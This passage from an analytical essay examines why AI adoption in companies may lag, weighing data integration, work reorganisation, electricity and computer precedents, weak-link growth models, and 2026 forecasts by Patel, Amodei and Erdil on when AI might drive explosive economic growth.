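Yu and colleagues found a similar curve in the profits of the large companies they studied. Outside technology, companies in the pilot phase had profit margins about 2.7 percentage points lower than companies that reported no AI use, while those with AI throughout the business had margins 12.6 points higher. The second figure is based on only 19 companies, and the dip is no longer statistically significant once the researchers account for events that affected a whole sector in a given year. They don't claim that AI caused the higher profits, since profitable companies can better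 afford it, and they found no gain in revenue per employee. They list data pipelines among the upfront costs that could explain the dip, along with computing infrastructure, connecting the models and reorganising work, but they had no figures to separate these costs.

The disruption in the factories came when AI was already in use, so the plants must have had the data it needed. Reorganising work is therefore a separate obstacle from data integration, and would remain even if integration cost nothing. It also gives managers a reason to delay adoption, whatever the state of their data, because they can expect to lose money before they gain any.

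### Software, where the material is already digital

Software companies have few of the problems that Constantin describes. Code is text, a team usually keeps it in one shared place with a full history of changes, and the programmers who want help from an AI tool already have permission to read it. If data integration is a large part of what slows AI adoption in other industries, software companies should have adopted AI quickly, and they have. Among S&P 500 companies in software and services, 77% scored 4 or 5 in 2025, more than in any other industry. But programmers know more about AI than most workers, and current models are especially good at writing code, so the state of the data doesn't fully explain the fast adoption.

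The effect on finished products has been much smaller. Demirer, Musolff and Yang, whose research MIT Sloan reported in September 2026, found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180% but software releases by only 30%. People still have to decide what to build, review the code and take responsibility for shipping it. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) places AI-assisted programming at the bottom of its own J-curve, where companies have the tools but lack precise specifications and good ways of checking the output. The paper also promotes a method for supplying these, so its diagnosis is not entirely impartial, but it fits the gap between coding and releases.

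A chip plant with fully integrated data would run into similar limits. An AI system might suggest a hundred process changes in an afternoon, but engineers would still have to test them on real wafers before risking a customer's batch.

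## What slow integration would mean for growth forecasts

Waiting for test wafers delays one plant by a few weeks. Constantin discussed the effect of such delays on a whole economy only by comparison with business computers. For each use, executives had to decide to buy computers, and employees had to work out what to do with them. Computerization made many fortunes, but some tasks stayed manual long after others were fully digital.

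The Effective Altruism Forum post that used Constantin's essay to argue against a fast takeoff said electricity was delayed for decades because existing infrastructure had to change first. Its writer argued that even if AI is technically unprecedented, it will spread through familiar social institutions.

### Electricity and computers as precedents

In a talk for the Internet Archive about *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay he wrote with Arvind Narayanan, the computer scientist Sayash Kapoor compared the adoption of AI to that of electricity. He said the dynamo dates from around the 1880s, but electrified factories came only about 40 years later. Manufacturers first had to develop electric machines. They then tried fitting them into existing factories, and when that didn't work, they eventually reorganised the factories around electricity. Kapoor expects AI to need similar stages, and some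 of the obstacles he describes have nothing to do with data. Aviation and nuclear power require systems that are 99.999% reliable, and he says that getting language models from 90% to that level has been very hard. Even a flawless legal AI could run into rules about who may practise law. If AI causes job losses, he expects them to take decades.

The precedent of electricity does not show that AI will take as long. *Why I think AI take off is relatively slow* states that electricity took up to forty years to spread, but predicts that AI will spread faster. A factory owner who switched to electricity had to buy new machines and rearrange the building, but an office can often try an AI tool on the computers it already has. Simple uses of AI have spread quickly, though Constantin was writing about deeper ones.

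Slow adoption alone can't explain why computers didn't speed up American growth, since companies did eventually adopt them almost everywhere. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) quotes the economist Charles Jones, who points out that a computer on a desk now has roughly 100 million times the computing power of the best machines of the early 1970s. American growth stayed near 2% a year throughout that period.

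### How a delay changes the growth rate

If AI causes a one-time doubling of what the world can produce, spread evenly over *T* years, it adds 2^(1/*T*) − 1 to growth each year. For a tenfold gain, it adds 10^(1/*T*) − 1.

| Years over which the gain arrives | Added growth per year, output doubles | Added growth per year, output rises tenfold |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 40 | 1.7% | 5.9% |
| 20 | 3.5% | 12.2% |
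| 10 | 7.2% | 25.9% |
| 5 | 14.9% | 58.5% |

*Explosive growth from AI automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) defines explosive growth as a year in which world output exceeds its previous peak by more than 30%. Measuring from the peak excludes recoveries from a crash. To add 30% a year, a doubling of output would have to arrive within about 2.6 years, and a tenfold gain within about 8.8. So for a gain of fixed size, how long companies take to integrate their data could determine whether growth is explosive or merely high. Adoption is rarely even, though. If half of a twenty-year doubling arrived in the middle five years, growth in those years would be about 7% a year instead of 3.5%.

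The result changes if the technology keeps improving. Suppose that from 2030 the best available AI would let companies produce 30% more each year than the year before, but companies always lag ten years behind it. In 2040, they would produce only about a fourteenth of what the technology allows, but their output would then start growing by 30% a year, as fast as it would have without the lag.

A lengthening lag lowers the growth rate. If companies fall another six months behind every year, they absorb only half a year's progress each year, and growth is 14%. If they catch up by six months every year, growth is 48% until the lag is gone.

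Constantin's account doesn't clearly imply that the lag will grow. A company that has matched its machine logs to its inspection forms can use the matched data with the next model too, so later improvements should reach it sooner than the first one did. But a more powerful system may need wider access to the company's data, and its vendor may have to run new pilots before managers trust it.

Erdil and Besiroglu study delays in a model where the economy reinvests a share *s* of its output in capital and in AI systems that do the work of people. Even with no further technical progress, growth exceeds 30% a year if an AI that matches one worker costs less than about $150,000 × *s*^(10/7). They estimate that enough hardware to match the brain's computation costs about $15,000. If an AI worker cost that much, reinvesting 20% of output would be enough. Adding delays of a few years between the investment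 and the new AI workers reduces the predicted growth only slightly.

This is a good answer to the objection that building the machines takes time. It is less useful against Constantin's argument, because the model assumes that AI can already replace a worker and that companies put it to work. Erdil and Besiroglu list the speed of automation among their main uncertainties. They put the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century at about even.

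### Weak links

Growth can also stay low because some essential work, which economists call a "weak link", remains unautomated. A standard illustration is the space shuttle Challenger, lost in 1986 because one part failed. Suppose that every product needs all its tasks in fixed proportions, and that workers freed from automated tasks move to the remaining ones. Automating 2% of the work then raises output by only about 2%, even if the machines are free and infinitely fast. Automating half doubles output, 90% raises it tenfold and 99% a hundredfold, so most of the gain comes near the end. Jones (2026) concludes in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that faster growth requires automating the vast majority of weak links, which delays the large gains.

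Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, apply this idea to American economic history. They estimate that the productivity of capital on individual tasks has grown at least 3 percentage points a year faster than that of labour. Automation therefore raises growth by moving tasks from people to machines, which improve faster. Jones and Tonetti attribute around half of past growth to automation, according to Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026). The estimates are preliminary, and an earlier abstract, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026), gave a gap of at least 5 points on a slightly different measure.

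Jones and Tonetti's projections range widely. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, cites figures from their paper in which AI raises output by just 4% by 2040 and runaway growth may not be visible until the next century. *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), on the blog Bayesian Investor, reports that growth reaches 13% a year by 2040 in the paper's fastest scenario, which assumes "Moore's Law Everywhere". The blog's author expects automation to happen earlier than Jones and Tonetti assume, and partly for that reason expects growth of at least 30% a year by then. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026), which reviews the literature, describes a model in which growth can still run away despite bottlenecks, provided that automation advances fast enough.

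In these models, a weak link is work that production keeps requiring, such as deciding which hypothesis to test. Negotiating for data is essential and hard to automate, but it doesn't fit that definition, because a company negotiates for a table once and may use it for years. Data integration mostly affects how soon companies can automate their other tasks, and that timing accounts for much of the difference between a forecast of 13% and one of 30%. Constantin gives a reason to expect slower automation, but no figure to put into the models.

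### Routes around existing companies

Constantin conceded on LessWrong that these delays matter less if AI can raise output without going through existing companies, for example by running its own experiments. The commenter who raised this possibility added that such a system would start small, so it would transform the world mainly where a small prototype can multiply, as an engineered organism that feeds on landfill plastic might.

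In 2024 Constantin was confident about automating biology experiments that need only pipetting and imaging, and thought simple electronics tests were likely to follow. She expected the full range of laboratory chemistry to take much longer because its methods vary so much. In *Getting Back To It*, from February 2026, she wrote that closed-loop experimentation was probably still not happening at scale. In a closed loop, AI proposes experiments, has machines run them, analyses the results and repeats. Start-ups seemed to her to be ahead of large drug companies, which seemed to be hiring their first in-house teams for this work. She expected clear demonstrations in 2026 or 2027, and still thought full automation made most sense for high-throughput biological screening, which runs large numbers of similar tests.

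A start-up that generates its own results doesn't need a drug company's secret ones, but it still has to get a drug to patients. In a February 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (*Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*), Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, said that even if AI can invent a cure for every disease, someone has to manufacture the cures and take them through regulation. Distributing the COVID vaccines took a year and a half, and polio survives in some places half a century after a vaccine became available.

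Owning the company can also make data integration easier. Founders who build a company around AI can keep its records in one system from the first day. An investor who buys an old manufacturer gets the old records too, but can order managers to share them, whereas Palantir had to rely on its customers' executives to do that. The new company still has to build factories and learn how to run them, and the investor's staff still have to find out what the two identical sensor columns mean.

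*The Goodhart Singularity* (Reed, 2026) argues that AI cannot bypass the wider economy, because the data it needs doesn't exist until people deploy AI there. Reed thinks that AI improving itself inside a data centre would get better at tests without getting better at most jobs. This is the title's reference to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good one once people aim at it. For most work, the public record contains descriptions and advice but not the steps, so training on it is like learning chess from commentary without seeing the games. Code is an exception because the public text is the work itself. Reed doesn't think simulation solves the problem, because simulation can't show what customers will want before they have had a chance to choose.

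The example of the ten-year lag assumed that AI keeps improving at the same pace however slowly companies adopt it. If Reed is right that better AI depends on data from companies, slow adoption also slows the technology, and growth is lower as well as later. Constantin's premise that AI has to learn from business data is similar. Reed also concludes that AI companies may take over industries one at a time to get the data, a conclusion Constantin doesn't draw.

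Reed admits that the claim about missing data is partly a guess. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), Patel answers a similar objection with a study of public training datasets from 2019 to 2026. The study found that better data explained more of the progress in pretraining (the stage in which a model learns to predict text) than better model designs did. But the data improved mainly because researchers got better at filtering it and at making synthetic data, which they can do without access to a factory. Patel adds that better learning algorithms tend to help in many fields at once. His evidence shows that AI can keep getting better at predicting text without company data, but not that it can learn to run a chip plant that way.

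### Whether slow adoption shows missing capability

Patel has also challenged the idea that adoption is slow because companies are. On the Dwarkesh Podcast website in June 2025, he blamed the models rather than "stodgy" management for the failure of the largest American companies to transform their work with language models. He argued that the models lacked basic abilities, above all the ability to learn on the job. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, he went further and called talk of slow diffusion "cope". He argued that companies hire people all the time, although hiring is risky and new employees take months to become useful, while an AI as able as a person could read all of a company's messages and files in minutes and share what it learned with its other copies. He also quotes the researcher Steven Byrnes, who argues that human-level AI could join an economy immediately, as skilled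 immigrants do.

One of Patel's examples connects this objection to Constantin's argument. A biologist told him that part of her work was deciding whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage, a type of immune cell, or only looked like one. An AI researcher replied that training a model to do that would be easy. But each laboratory prepares slides in its own way, so the model would need new training for each laboratory and again for the next small task, while a person just learns the difference. Constantin's vendors likewise start almost from scratch with each client, and some of that work would be unnecessary if the models they install learned better from experience.

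Amodei's reply uses Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, as an example. A developer at a large company can set it up as easily as one at a start-up, but Amodei said that start-ups adopt such products many months earlier. Large companies have to get the tool through legal, security and compliance checks. Their leaders have to approve the spending and then explain the plan to managers who may have 3,000 developers to organise. Both kinds of company are offered the same model, so a missing capability can't easily explain the delay. Kapoor's example is less convincing. He says that models could write code for non-programmers for about three years before good applications made this popular, but the models also improved a great deal in those years.

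The comparison with new employees also leaves out how much access the AI may need. A new employee usually has defined duties, a manager and a set of permissions. AI that takes over one such position might fit in as quickly as Patel expects, but AI meant to improve a whole plant needs access that no single employee has.

Amodei's example supports a delay of months for an easy product, and he does not expect a delay of decades even for harder ones. He described customers as showing "fast adoption, but not infinitely fast". Anthropic's revenue had grown about tenfold a year, to between $9 billion and $10 billion in 2025. He thought AI that could match a "country of geniuses" could exist within one or two years, and that trillions of dollars in revenue might follow one or two years later, or at most five. As an AI executive, Amodei has reasons to predict fast growth, but he also stands to lose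 money if he underestimates the delay. He said that if Anthropic bought enough computing power for an expected $1 trillion in annual revenue and earned only $800 billion, it would go bankrupt.

### Forecasts from November 2026

By November 2026 Patel had become much more optimistic about AI capability. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) predicted that AI would match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and possibly within months. He expected it to be at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030. He did not translate these capability forecasts into forecasts of economic growth. In a reply to critics eleven days later, he repeated his earlier view that current models' poor learning limited their usefulness at work. His example was that GPT-6 could solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of the most famous open problems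 in mathematics, but couldn't be his video editor.

Ege Erdil, co-author of the 2023 review and now a researcher at Google DeepMind, was more cautious in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026). He gave about a 20% chance that an "intelligence explosion" would produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, who debated him, put it above 50%. Both figures are about capability, while Erdil's median date for full automation, 2040, is closer to a forecast of economic effect, though AI might be able to do all work some time before companies let it. He did not give a growth rate for that date.

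Adding Amodei's one to five years to Patel's 2030 would put the first trillions in AI revenue between 2031 and 2035. If the lag were as long as the one Kapoor gives for electricity, the main effects would come around 2070. Even the earlier dates don't imply explosive growth. World output is over $100 trillion a year, so $3 trillion of revenue would be less than 3% of it. Customers may gain far more from AI than they pay for it, but the difference depends on how much of their work still has to wait for people.
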